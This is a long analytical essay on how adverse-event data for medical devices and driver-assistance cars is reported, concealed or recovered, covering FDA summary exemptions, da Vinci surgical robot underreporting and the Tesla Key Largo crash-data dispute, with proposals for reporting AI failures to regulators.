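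The FDA began winding down the programme in 2017. It revoked many exemptions and made the remaining manufacturers file quarterly companion reports in MAUDE that gave the number of events but not the details. *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting for Devices* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agency still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports through the programme in the first nine months of 2018. In June 2019 the FDA revoked the exemptions of the last 13 manufacturers and published the summaries it had received since 1999.

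News reports gave different totals for the same release. ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* put it at more than 6 million reports, while KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* put it at 5.7 million. The FDA also counts over six million records, but some are supplements that add information about an event already listed. KFF Health News counted each report number once, so its figure is the better estimate of events, though it may be slightly low because some companies seem to have used the same number for more than one event. Adding either total to the counts in MAUDE would count some events twice, because the companion reports in MAUDE cover events that are also in the summaries.

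Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million of the 5.7 million reports and dental implants for 2.1 million. Common complaints about the meters were that they lost power, displayed incorrect messages or arrived damaged. These figures are the best argument for the programme, because a small staff could hardly have read millions of such reports one by one.

The files also contained 176 deaths. About two thirds fell under the exception for heart valves, but 59 should not have been there, and KFF Health News found that manufacturers appeared to have corrected only eight of those. The FDA said that the ineligible deaths made up 0.001% of all the reports and that its standard practice was to contact the manufacturer about them. Still, the small number of corrections suggests that nobody consistently enforced the rule requiring deaths to be reported publicly.

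### Did summaries help the FDA find new dangers?

Shuren defended the programme by saying that it let the FDA concentrate on new and poorly understood risks. The argument is plausible for glucose meters, although his statement gives no example of a danger that reviewers found sooner because of the programme. It is harder to make for staplers, because the FDA eventually decided that they needed much stricter control.

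The FDA put staplers in its lowest risk class in 1988 and exempted them from review before sale in 1994. S. Lori Brown, an FDA official, wrote in a 2004 article that manufacturers had filed more than 5,100 summary reports about staplers in the first 28 months of their exemption. Brown called 112 publicly reported deaths between 1994 and 2001 a "reason for concern". The FDA nevertheless left staplers in the lowest class for another 17 years.

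On 8 March 2019, the day after KFF Health News published its investigation, the FDA wrote to doctors about the risks of staplers and announced a meeting of outside experts. In April it proposed moving staplers for internal use to a higher class, and in May the experts agreed unanimously. FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) made the change final in October 2021. Manufacturers now have to submit these staplers for review before sale, test their performance and include specific warnings on the label.

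The FDA said that it was already assessing stapler reports when the story appeared, which is believable because it could hardly have analysed the 41,000 individual reports cited in its letter so quickly. Those reports were public and included 366 deaths, so secrecy cannot fully explain the delay in reclassifying staplers. But the FDA was still analysing the summary reports when it sent the letter, although it had been receiving them for about 18 years. If the summaries did help reviewers spot the scale of the problem sooner, that did not lead to a prompt reclassification.

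Keeping the reports unpublished may have weakened the FDA's own case. The law requires the FDA to rely on publicly available scientific evidence when it reclassifies a device, and its April proposal counted only the individual reports. Anyone may petition for a reclassification, but an outsider who did so before 2019 would have lacked about half of the reports.

### The voluntary programme for malfunctions

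The FDA did not give up on summaries. In 2018 it began a second programme, which it describes in FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*. The current rules are in FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting for Manufacturers* (2024). They fix several of the old faults:

| | Alternative summary reporting | Voluntary malfunction summaries |
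|---|---|---|
| Events | Serious injuries and malfunctions | Malfunctions only |
| Entry | The FDA approved each manufacturer's request | Any manufacturer of an eligible device may take part without applying |
| List of devices | Public at first, later withheld | Public list of eligible device types |
| Public information | Nothing until 2017, then quarterly totals | Number of events, a description and the results of the manufacturer's investigation |

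Manufacturers must file a separate summary for each combination of brand, model and problem. They must return to individual reports during a recall for the same problem, or when the FDA asks them to. They must also report the first malfunction of a new type individually. New categories of device generally can't become eligible for summary reporting for two years.

The public can therefore see much more than before, but the database is still awkward to search. If a manufacturer summarises 156 malfunctions, they appear in MAUDE as one entry that includes the number, so a researcher who counts entries will miss 155 of them. Until August 2024 manufacturers put that number in the free-text description, but it now has its own field. Summaries are also slow, since a company that learns of a malfunction on 1 January has until 30 April to report it. And the manufacturer decides, at least initially,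 whether a malfunction is of a new type.

More than 5,600 types of device, or 87% of the total, were eligible for the programme in 2019, including cardiac stents and mechanical heart valves. The programme also covers many AI-enabled devices.

### A summary rule for AI failures

AI regulators will probably need summaries too. A chatbot that misstates the dose of a drug may repeat the mistake thousands of times before its provider corrects it, and thousands of near-identical reports would overwhelm a small staff, as they did at the FDA. A law could let providers report such failures in summaries while requiring an individual report for every death or serious injury.

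The regulator should have to publish a list of exemptions, naming the provider, AI system and exact failure that each one covers. Kessler's list shows that voluntary publication can lapse without outsiders noticing. A law could prevent this by making an exemption valid only while it appears on the public list.

The number of failures should appear in the same database as the individual reports, in a field that search tools add up automatically. If the database also listed the number of conversations and the model version, people could see whether the failure was becoming more common. Counts alone would still have the weakness of the FDA's spreadsheets, in which a new problem could be recorded under an old code. The regulator could reduce that risk by choosing a random sample of the bundled cases and reading the deployment data behind them.

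Each exemption also needs an expiry date. Stapler malfunctions became eligible for summaries around 2001 and remained so until February 2019, long after Brown had raised concerns. A one-year limit would make the regulator check every year whether the failure was still well understood. An AI exemption should also end when the provider replaces the model, since the same wrong answer may have a different cause in the new one. Renewals would take staff time, and a busy regulator might miss the deadline. The provider should then have to file individual reports again, which would give it a strong reason to apply early and supply the evidence.

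## The da Vinci surgical robot: missing reports, lawsuits and machine logs

The FDA cleared the da Vinci in 2000, and surgeons had used it on more than a million patients by 2013. Some of those patients sued, leaving accounts of their injuries in court files, and several hospitals published their own counts of robot failures. Researchers could compare these records, which Intuitive had not written, with MAUDE. They found a few serious injuries that nobody had reported to the FDA and signs that thousands of malfunctions were missing from MAUDE.

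### Injuries found in court files

In 2013 Cooper, Makary and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University counted the deaths and injuries in the da Vinci reports the FDA received between January 2000 and August 2012. They found 71 deaths and 174 injuries, together fewer than one for every 4,000 operations. The count leaves out thousands of reports of mishaps that harmed nobody, according to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *New concerns on robotic surgeries*.

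The researchers then searched federal court records and press stories for injured patients and looked for each one in MAUDE. They found eight cases in which reporting had fallen short, and in five of them nobody had filed a report at all. In the other three the report was late or wrongly filed. Two reports arrived 930 and 292 days after the operation, according to Lowes in *Complications of Robotic Surgery Underreported* (2013). One patient was injured and died in 2009, but the FDA received a matching report only in 2010, two weeks after the Wall Street Journal described the case, according to KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?*

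Makary told Clark (2013), in *Injuries Linked to Da Vinci Surgeries Underreported, Researchers Say*, that if 60% of such severe cases (five of eight) went unreported, many milder ones probably did too. But if the researchers singled out those eight because the reporting had failed, the percentage doesn't measure how often injuries in general go unreported. Measuring that would require listing injured patients without first looking at MAUDE, then counting how many appear in it. Makary also knew of a lawyer in Louisiana who had found about 20 patients harmed in robotic surgery, equal to 8% of the national total. That suggests underreporting more strongly, although a surgeon's mistake could have caused some of those injuries and a few may be among the 245.

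Hospitals in Pennsylvania had reported 722 safety events in robotic surgery to a state agency since 2005, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Robotic-Assisted Surgery*. Of these, 177 injured a patient, and ten of those patients died. One state seems unlikely to have accounted for so large a share of the country's injuries, so hospitals evidently knew of much harm that never reached MAUDE. But they classified 175 of the 177 as complications or errors in treatment. Hospital staff may not have seen these as device problems, and in many cases they may have been right.

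Intuitive objected that it "can only report adverse events after it becomes aware of them". This is a good answer to part of the criticism, because the 30-day deadline runs from the day the company learns of an event, so a report that arrives 930 days after surgery can still be on time. Intuitive also invited the researchers to study underreporting in open and laparoscopic surgery. Without such a study, nobody can tell whether reporting was worse for the robot than for ordinary instruments.

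Hospitals were part of the problem, because few seem to report anything despite their legal duties. The number that filed at least one device report fell from 823 in 2003 to 519 in 2007, according to a federal inspector general's report cited in a Bloomberg article that Claims Journal carried. But Intuitive also failed to report some problems it knew about. After an inspection, the FDA sent the company a warning letter in July 2013 for not adequately reporting some adverse events and some corrections to its devices.

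### Hospitals counted more malfunctions than the FDA received

For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues wrote software to search 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 and extract details from the free-text narratives. It found 10,624 events involving surgical robots, about 98% of them reported by manufacturers and distributors. The events included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, and the rest were of another type or had no type recorded. In 160 cases, the reporter had classified the event as "malfunction" or "other" even though the narrative described an injured patient.

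The narratives often gave too little detail to explain what had happened. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports from before 2013 and found that most contained little or no information. The people who filed the reports attributed half of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and gave no cause for almost a third. Most of these judgements came from the manufacturer, though they may be sound.

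US surgeons performed about 1,745,000 robotic operations over the same period, so the 8,061 malfunctions amount to a rate of 0.46%. Hospitals that had published their own records reported rates from 0.4% to 8%, with an average of 3%. The table shows how many malfunctions each rate would imply nationally.

| Assumed malfunction rate | Expected malfunctions, 2000–2013 | Share that reached MAUDE |
|---|---|---|
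| 0.4% (lowest hospital result) | 7,000 | All of them |
| 1.9% (low end of the 95% confidence interval for the average) | 33,000 | 24% |
| 3% (hospital average) | 52,000 | 15% |
| 4.2% (high end of the interval) | 73,000 | 11% |
| 8% (highest hospital result) | 140,000 | 6% |

If the average held nationwide, about 44,000 malfunctions would be missing from MAUDE, or roughly 85% of the total. This estimate is rough because the hospital studies counted mechanical, electrical and software failures before or during an operation, while manufacturers have to report only the potentially dangerous ones to the FDA. A camera that needed a restart before the first incision might count in a hospital's study but not be reportable. The hospitals that published results may also have been unusual, for instance because they had older robots or a recent run of failures.

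Counting only the operations that surgeons had to finish without the robot makes the comparison depend less on what someone calls a malfunction. In the hospital studies, robot failures forced a switch to another technique in an average of 0.9% of operations. MAUDE contained 630 malfunction reports that mentioned such a switch, or 0.036% of operations, so the hospitals' rate was 25 times as high. Some of the gap must come from reports that left out how the operation ended, and a switch is not reportable in itself. But differences in definition seem unlikely to explain all of it.

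The number of operations also came from Intuitive. Alemzadeh and colleagues took it from the company's annual reports and, for 2004 to 2009, from measurements of graphs in its investor presentations. When two figures disagreed, they used the larger, so their rates are minimum estimates. Insurance claims provide an independent but incomplete count. *Claims-Based Studies Underestimate Adoption of Robotic Surgery* (DuCoin, 2026) describes a test on nearly three million procedures in which claims codes missed robotic operations. Outsiders therefore depend on Intuitive for most of the reports and for the number of operations needed to calculate rates.

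These figures are old, but researchers still use them. In *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence published up to May 2026 but took their main adverse event rates from Alemzadeh and colleagues.

### Why reports surged in 2012 and 2013

The FDA received 1,595 reports about robotic surgery in 2012 and 3,697 in the first ten months of 2013. Growth in the robot's use explains little of this increase, since operations worldwide rose by only 18% in the first nine months of 2013. Alemzadeh and colleagues found an average of about 550 events per 100,000 US operations between 2004 and 2011, and about 1,000 in 2013. Injuries and deaths stayed at around 83 per 100,000 from 2007 onwards, so almost all of the increase in the rate came from events in which nobody was hurt.

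The best explanation for many of those is that Intuitive changed what it reported in 2012, mainly about broken cables inside the instruments. The rate of reported instrument breakages jumped after the middle of that year, several months before the robot's safety became a news story. The cables could have been breaking just as often before, while Intuitive judged that most breakages did not need a report.

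Publicity probably added to the increase in 2013. The FDA raised concerns about robotic surgery early that year, and the press covered them. A surgeon who did not report a broken instrument in 2011 might have told Intuitive about the same fault in 2013. Intuitive would then have filed the report, so publicity could have increased reporting even though few reports in MAUDE are voluntary. William Maisel, then chief scientist of the FDA's device centre, thought that media attention, recalls and greater use had all contributed, but nobody has measured how much each added.

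Lawsuits, by contrast, bring old injuries to light. Angela Wonson, an Intuitive spokeswoman, told Bloomberg that when a patient who had surgery years ago hires a lawyer and the lawyer sends Intuitive a claim, the company has to file a report. The FDA received 938 injury reports in 2013, two thirds of the total for all 14 years, along with 58 reports of deaths. US surgeons performed a little over 350,000 da Vinci operations in 2012. Even allowing for growth, a rate of 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations implies only about 350 in 2013, so most of the patients in that year's reports had probably been hurt earlier.

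Only 40 of the 10,624 events were marked as coming from articles or legal disputes, even though Intuitive itself said that lawsuits contributed to the surge. Many reports probably did not mention that the company had heard from a lawyer. Some reports of old injuries may also have come from the company's own files. The FDA had begun examining reports about the robot in 2011, and a manufacturer under inspection has good reason to look again at complaints it once set aside. Lawsuits and inspections both produce late reports of old events, so the public data cannot separate their effects.

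Lauren Burch, another Intuitive spokeswoman, told CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, that a rise in reports "does not necessarily represent a recent spike in adverse events". The FDA partly agreed, and the evidence mostly supports both. The surge looks like another case of stimulated reporting, but that does not make the additional reports false. The 2013 rate of about 1% was closer to the hospitals' 3% than the earlier rate, which suggests that MAUDE was less complete in the earlier years, when its reported rate was lower.

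### Event dates, report dates and lawsuits

A wave of lawsuits can easily mislead someone reading the data. Suppose a robot injures 100 patients every year and the manufacturer promptly learns of 20 of them. In 2013, lawyers tell the manufacturer about 60 more injuries from each of the previous three years.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients injured | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
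| Reports by date of report | 20 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Reports by date of injury, counted at the end of 2013 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Reports by date of report, without lawsuits | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Injuries appear to rise tenfold when counted by the date of the report. When they are counted by the date of the injury, the robot looks four times safer in 2013, because lawyers have not yet found the patients injured that year. Excluding reports that came from lawsuits gives the correct trend but only a fifth of the true number of injuries. To interpret the reports correctly, researchers need both dates and a label showing which reports came from lawsuits.

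The flat injury rate that Alemzadeh and colleagues found has the same weakness as the third row. They counted each event in the year it happened, and their data ended in December 2013. Anupama Raaman, a patient in Phoenix, spent four months in hospital in 2010 after a robotic hysterectomy, and doctors found a hole in her intestine. Intuitive first heard of the injury in October 2013, through a legal claim. If other claims took three years to arrive, many injuries from 2012 and 2013 were still missing from the data, and the true rate could have been rising.

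Lawsuits can also add new information about an event already in the database. Michael Grasso had robotic prostate surgery in 2010. Intuitive filed a report that year that listed the robot's error codes but no injury. Grasso later sued, alleging nerve damage in several limbs, and Intuitive said it learned of this only from the lawsuit in March 2013. Correcting the original report changes the event from a malfunction to an injury three years after it happened, while filing a new report may lead a researcher to count one operation twice. Linking the two reports and recording the date the company learned of the injury would avoid both problems.

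### One public report for about 1,400 alleged injuries

The FDA separated lawsuits from other reports, but kept most of the details out of MAUDE, its public database. Within months of the study by Cooper, Makary and colleagues, the agency gave Intuitive a "litigation complaint summary reporting" exemption, distinct from the one for stapler malfunctions, according to KFF Health News. Under it, the company could file a single injury report in MAUDE and send the FDA a spreadsheet of the injuries alleged in lawsuits.

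Intuitive's first such report covered about 1,400 alleged injuries, some of which dated back to 2004. Later ones covered 99 and 130. Alemzadeh and colleagues had found about as many injury reports, 1,391, in the entire public record from 2000 to 2013. Some injuries may be in both groups, and an allegation in a lawsuit does not prove that the robot hurt anyone. But a researcher counting MAUDE entries would have counted Intuitive's first report as one injury. Alemzadeh, who was using MAUDE data to develop software that would catch errors during robotic surgery, told KFF Health News that she had not known about the exemption.

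The FDA had reasons to treat lawsuits separately. Claims can arrive in large batches, years after the event, and may repeat injuries already in the database. They also give a skewed picture of what goes wrong. Keenan and colleagues describe 61 US malpractice cases over robotic surgery, in which hysterectomies made up 42% and most claims concerned human error rather than a faulty device. Between 2014 and 2021, 78% of the outcomes were verdicts for the defence. These cases were mostly about medical care, not the robot's design, but they show why the FDA could not treat each claim as a device failure. If 1,400 claims had appeared in MAUDE without a label, the robot's recorded injuries might have doubled almost at once.

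None of this required the FDA to keep the spreadsheets from the public. Pelvic mesh, a fabric-like implant that supports organs in the pelvis, shows how much the exemption could conceal. In 2011 the FDA warned that serious complications such as pain and infection were "not rare". It later gave mesh manufacturers the same exemption for lawsuits, and a single public report could then cover as many as 1,175 injured patients. In 2017 eight manufacturers used the exemption to report nearly 12,000 injuries. Anyone who noticed a summary and wanted the details had to request them from the FDA, which could take two years, far too long for surgeons deciding whether to implant mesh.

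The FDA handled a later case more openly. Thousands of women sued Bayer, the manufacturer of Essure, a small metal coil that doctors placed in the fallopian tubes to prevent pregnancy. In 2020 the FDA let Bayer use spreadsheets to report events it had found in social media posts that came up in the litigation, and the agency published the spreadsheets on its website. Readers could see the individual entries and distinguish these second-hand accounts from ordinary reports. Including them in MAUDE with a label would have been better still, because a normal search would then have found them.

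### What the robot records and who can read it

Better dates and labels would help people count injuries, but investigators need the machine's logs to learn why a particular robot failed. A da Vinci records faults as numbered error codes, which Intuitive's engineers use to diagnose problems. The robot can also produce detailed data about the surgeon's actions. *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery* (Ueki, Hara and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that drew more than 40 measures of performance from the da Vinci, including camera movements, clutch use and how surgeons applied electrical energy.

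Such energy data might show how long current kept flowing when the da Vinci 5 shut down with an instrument inside a patient. But a robot in a research project may keep more data than one in everyday use, and the MAUDE report does not indicate whether Intuitive had that data.

Hospital staff can see the error messages on the robot's screens, but they usually call an Intuitive engineer to find out how to respond. The company also interprets the logs afterwards. In another case in the *Citizen Petition*, a surgeon was removing lymph nodes near large blood vessels in a patient's chest when the robot announced that it was about to shut down. The screens went black and the arms froze. After a reboot, the team completed the operation. Intuitive's analysts later examined a returned component and found several errors in the logs, but could not reproduce the failure.

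Sometimes hospital staff cannot reach the logs. This happened to one team that had to undock its da Vinci by hand after a power cut. The crash may have caused this, rather than a restriction on what hospitals are allowed to see. The passage quoted in the petition mentions a completed investigation but gives no findings.

The petitioners had to rely on the narratives in incident reports. They searched by keyword and found 928 reports of possible power problems with da Vinci robots received by the FDA since January 2025. They then filtered by the da Vinci 5's clearance number and read the remaining 50 reports individually. They estimate that a restart takes between 2 and 30 minutes but acknowledge having little data. If the robots' logs record when each restart began and ended, Intuitive could measure the duration directly. It could also look for interruptions that hospitals never reported.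 Besides a recall, the petitioners want the FDA to warn hospitals and the public and to investigate whether Intuitive broke the rules on device design. The logs would be useful evidence in that investigation, whether they supported Intuitive or the petitioners.

Service contracts may make it harder for a hospital to bring in its own expert. Franciscan Alliance's *Class Action Complaint* (2021), filed by several hospitals, alleges that Intuitive requires customers to use it for all repairs and voids the robot's warranty if they use anyone else. It also alleges that Intuitive encrypts some of the software needed for maintenance and hides it from the robot's owners. The hospitals sued over the price of repairs and instruments, not access to evidence. But if their description is accurate, a hospital that had an independent engineer open up a robot after an injury would risk losing its warranty,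 and the engineer might not be able to read all the software.

The most serious allegation in the complaint concerns a hospital that had tried an outside repair company. According to the complaint, Intuitive could monitor the hospital's robot in real time, and the robot stopped working during an operation, so the surgeons had to finish by hand. Intuitive (2025) denies that it can shut down a da Vinci remotely during a procedure. In a statement first published in July 2021, the company said that a robot may stop automatically if someone operates it unsafely or it detects a serious error. It added that security controls prevent access to systems that could change the robot's behaviour during surgery.

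Intuitive's explanation is plausible, since any surgical robot needs to stop when it detects a dangerous fault. A complete log should show whether an internal error or an outside command came first. However, the company's denial covers only remote shutdown, not whether its staff can read a robot's data remotely. Intuitive has also defended its control over servicing and instruments on patient safety grounds. In January 2025 it announced that a court had ruled in its favour on all the antitrust claims in a separate case brought by a company called SIS. That judgment concerned competition, so it does not settle who should be able to examine a robot after a patient is hurt.

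Losing physical evidence can badly weaken a patient's case. April Strange, aged 33, bled to death in 2013 during an operation to remove a benign growth from her liver. Her surgeon testified that a stapler had malfunctioned, but someone had thrown it away after the operation. Its manufacturer, Covidien, argued that her husband could not prove a specific defect, and later agreed to settle the family's claims for $250,000. With a surgical robot, a patient could lose access to similar evidence if an engineer replaces the faulty board and takes it back to the manufacturer before anyone acting for the patient has asked to see it.

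### Research with logs from a Japanese robot

Ueki and colleagues, surgeons at Kobe University in Japan, studied raw logs from a different robot, the hinotori, collected during operations to remove the prostate. The robot recorded the position of the surgeon's two hand controllers once a second. The researchers analysed the stage in which the surgeon sews the bladder back to the urethra, and compared the movements with each patient's medical record. Certified experts took an average of 45.5 minutes over this stage, and other surgeons took 67.8. Five patients had leaks where the tissue was joined, and the surgeons' hand movements in those operations differed markedly from those in the rest. Five cases are far too few to establish a cause, but an investigator would want to make this kind of comparison after an injury. The hospital could make it because it had both the logs and the patients'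 outcomes.

The study also shows that logging can be unreliable. Of 132 consecutive operations, only 98 had complete logs for the stage the researchers wanted to examine. They excluded the other 34, mainly because of network failures soon after the hospital began using the robot. If a patient had been injured in one of those 34 operations, the record of that stage would have been incomplete, even though nobody had tried to hide or delete anything. One reading a second is also slow for investigating an accident, because the robot would record each hand's position only two or three times during a fault that lasted two or three seconds.

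Access to hinotori data is not fully independent of industry either. *Evaluation of Experienced Manipulation Characteristics in Robotic Surgery Using Log Data* (Saito, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2026) used logs of instrument positions, pedal use and errors from 12 surgeons moving beads, cutting rubber and sewing on models. The researchers obtained the data through the robot's support network, which Sysmex Corporation had developed. Sysmex also funded the project and provided technical help. The network's display did not show the exact coordinates of the instrument tips, so the researchers needed a separate system to get them. This arrangement works well when the company and the hospital both want to train better surgeons, but after an injury the hospital might need the same help from a company that could be liable for what the logs show.

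## Driver assistance and driverless cars: crash data held by the maker

Many new cars send their makers a record of a crash within minutes. Anyone who sues the maker over the crash must then ask it for the evidence. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a death in Florida, Tesla said it could not find the most important record, although the file had been on its servers since the night of the crash.

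### The Key Largo crash and the missing snapshot

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

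The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what normally happens to the data after a Tesla crashes. The car's computer compresses its records into a file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sends it to the company. Tesla's system unpacks the file, spreads the contents across its servers and indexes them by the computer's ID and the trip's ID. Staff can then make an "augmented video" showing what the car detected and what it was about to do.

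McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes, and Tesla's servers confirmed that it had arrived. The car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking marks the storage space as free for reuse, but the data stays there until something overwrites it.

The police came close to finding that copy. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, citing the trial transcripts, reports that a Tesla lawyer told David Riso, the highway patrol's investigator, that he didn't need a subpoena and dictated what he should request by letter. Tesla sent call logs and an owner's manual, but not the snapshot. In June 2019 Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data and told him it was corrupted.

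The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. Switching the computer on was risky because it could start a software update that would overwrite the unlinked file.

The injured man and the dead woman's family asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but neither of the two IDs, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. At a hearing in May 2024 it told the court that it had no more log data to hand over.

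That August the plaintiffs got the two computers back from the highway patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer to see what was on it, but the plaintiffs refused and instead obtained an exact copy of its memory. In October a hacker known as greentheonly opened the copy and within minutes found the data, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

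### What the jury saw and decided

The augmented video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, or 91 feet a second, those distances left roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also contended that the radar had detected the parked Tahoe from over 350 feet, or nearly four seconds away.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told jurors that the recording proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that it proved the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Two seconds is very little time to look up from the floor and brake, so Tesla's argument depends on what an attentive driver would have seen earlier.

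In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

### Was the failure deliberate?

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour as a penalty. In April 2025 she refused because she found too little evidence that Tesla had meant to withhold or destroy anything, though she called its failure to find the file negligent. She found that the plaintiffs had received everything in time for the trial, but ordered Tesla to pay what they had spent recovering and testing the data.

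Tesla says it searched diligently and made a mistake. Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". In his opening statement he told jurors that Tesla would never think of hiding the data, because it showed that McGee had time to react. Nobody has fully explained how the file went missing from the index. According to Law360, David Shoemaker, who manages software for Autopilot, testified that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but he could not say how or why. Thadani and Siddiqui describe testimony from an Autopilot software manager that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy. This could have been an accident, since people do delete the wrong files, but the testimony doesn't rule out concealment.

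Some later coverage overstates the judge's findings. Electrek wrote in July 2026 that the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, but that finding appears to come from another Florida lawsuit, over a death that the plaintiffs blame on a car's suspension. Electrek had earlier reported that the judge in that case was Michael Robinson, who found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two 2023 orders to hand over documents. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Tesla produced 123,000 pages of inspection reports, photos, videos and other testing documents four days before the hearing. The ruling is a reason to be wary of Tesla's assurances, but it does not show what happened to the Key Largo snapshot.

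In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had called three witnesses solely to discuss its handling of the data. Judge Bloom had decided during the trial that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the car's defects. One of the plaintiffs' experts said afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Tesla's complaint has some merit, because a jury that did so would have punished the company for a cover-up that the judge had not found to have happened.

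Bloom nevertheless upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of those three states and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, filed briefs supporting Tesla. The states want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a case page last updated on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

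### A second copy outside Tesla's control

The plaintiffs recovered the snapshot because a second copy existed on hardware that Tesla did not hold. They were also lucky that the highway patrol had kept the computers, that nothing had overwritten the file, and that they found someone who could read Tesla's format.

Other victims may lose their crash data. Michael Nelson, a lawyer who works on vehicle technology, has seen insurers sell wrecked cars for salvage and the parts end up all over North America. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), he advises owners to ask their insurer to put the car on hold. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that nobody should touch the computer and that someone should document who handles its memory card. Even then, the data may be unreadable. Greentheonly said Tesla had tightened its controls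 and that he could not extract the same data from a crash today.

The result would probably have been very different if Autopilot had run only on Tesla's servers, as most chatbots run on their providers' servers. The police would have had no computer to keep, and the plaintiffs would have had no recovered file and no proof that Tesla had received one. The plaintiffs could have asked the court to let a neutral expert search the servers, but Tesla had already told the court that it had searched, and they would have had little evidence that Tesla was wrong. Outsiders could not have told whether Tesla had made an honest mistake or lied. The plaintiffs' lawyers were already preparing for trial without the snapshot when they turned to the highway patrol.

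### Who owns the data in a car

Most US cars have an event data recorder, a function that saves a few seconds of readings, such as speed, braking and seat belt use, around a crash. Federal rules standardise what these recorders save and require manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading them is commercially available, so investigators can usually read the data without the manufacturer's help.

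The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a recorder the property of the car's owner, or the lessee if the car is leased. Other people generally need that person's consent or a court's permission to read it, except for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic safety research that protects the owner's identity.

The law would have given the victims in Key Largo little direct help, because McGee owned the car. They would have needed his consent or a court order. It also covers only data kept in the recorder, and the federal definition of a recorder excludes audio and video. The Act therefore did not make McGee the owner of the camera footage on Tesla's servers:

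| | Event data recorder | Snapshot sent to Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Seconds of basic readings | Camera video, sensor data and Autopilot's decisions |
| Where it is | In the car | On Tesla's servers, with a temporary copy in the car |
| Owner under the 2015 Act | The car's owner or lessee | Not covered once it is on the servers |
| Tool for reading it | Commercially available | Tesla's own software, or an expert who can decode the files |

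Crash recorder data is better protected than the newer video and system data, which is much more useful for finding out why an automated system failed. A recorder can show that a car did not brake, but investigators need the video and system data to learn whether the system detected the pedestrian.

Outside access to crash data can also clear a manufacturer. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board examined a crash in Texas in which a Tesla hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That conclusion is more convincing from the board than it would have been from Tesla.

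### The federal crash reporting order

Lawsuits reveal what happened in a few crashes, usually years later. To learn about crashes sooner, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order in June 2021. It first covered 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). These companies make or operate vehicles with Level 2 driver assistance, such as Autopilot, which a driver must supervise constantly, or with automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), which do the driving themselves, at least under some conditions.

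A company has to report a crash if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched itself off just before impact. NHTSA has relaxed some of the other rules:

| | Original order, 2021 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day after the company learns of the crash, with an update on the tenth day | Five days |
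| Driver assistance crash whose only serious result is that a vehicle needs towing | Report | No report |
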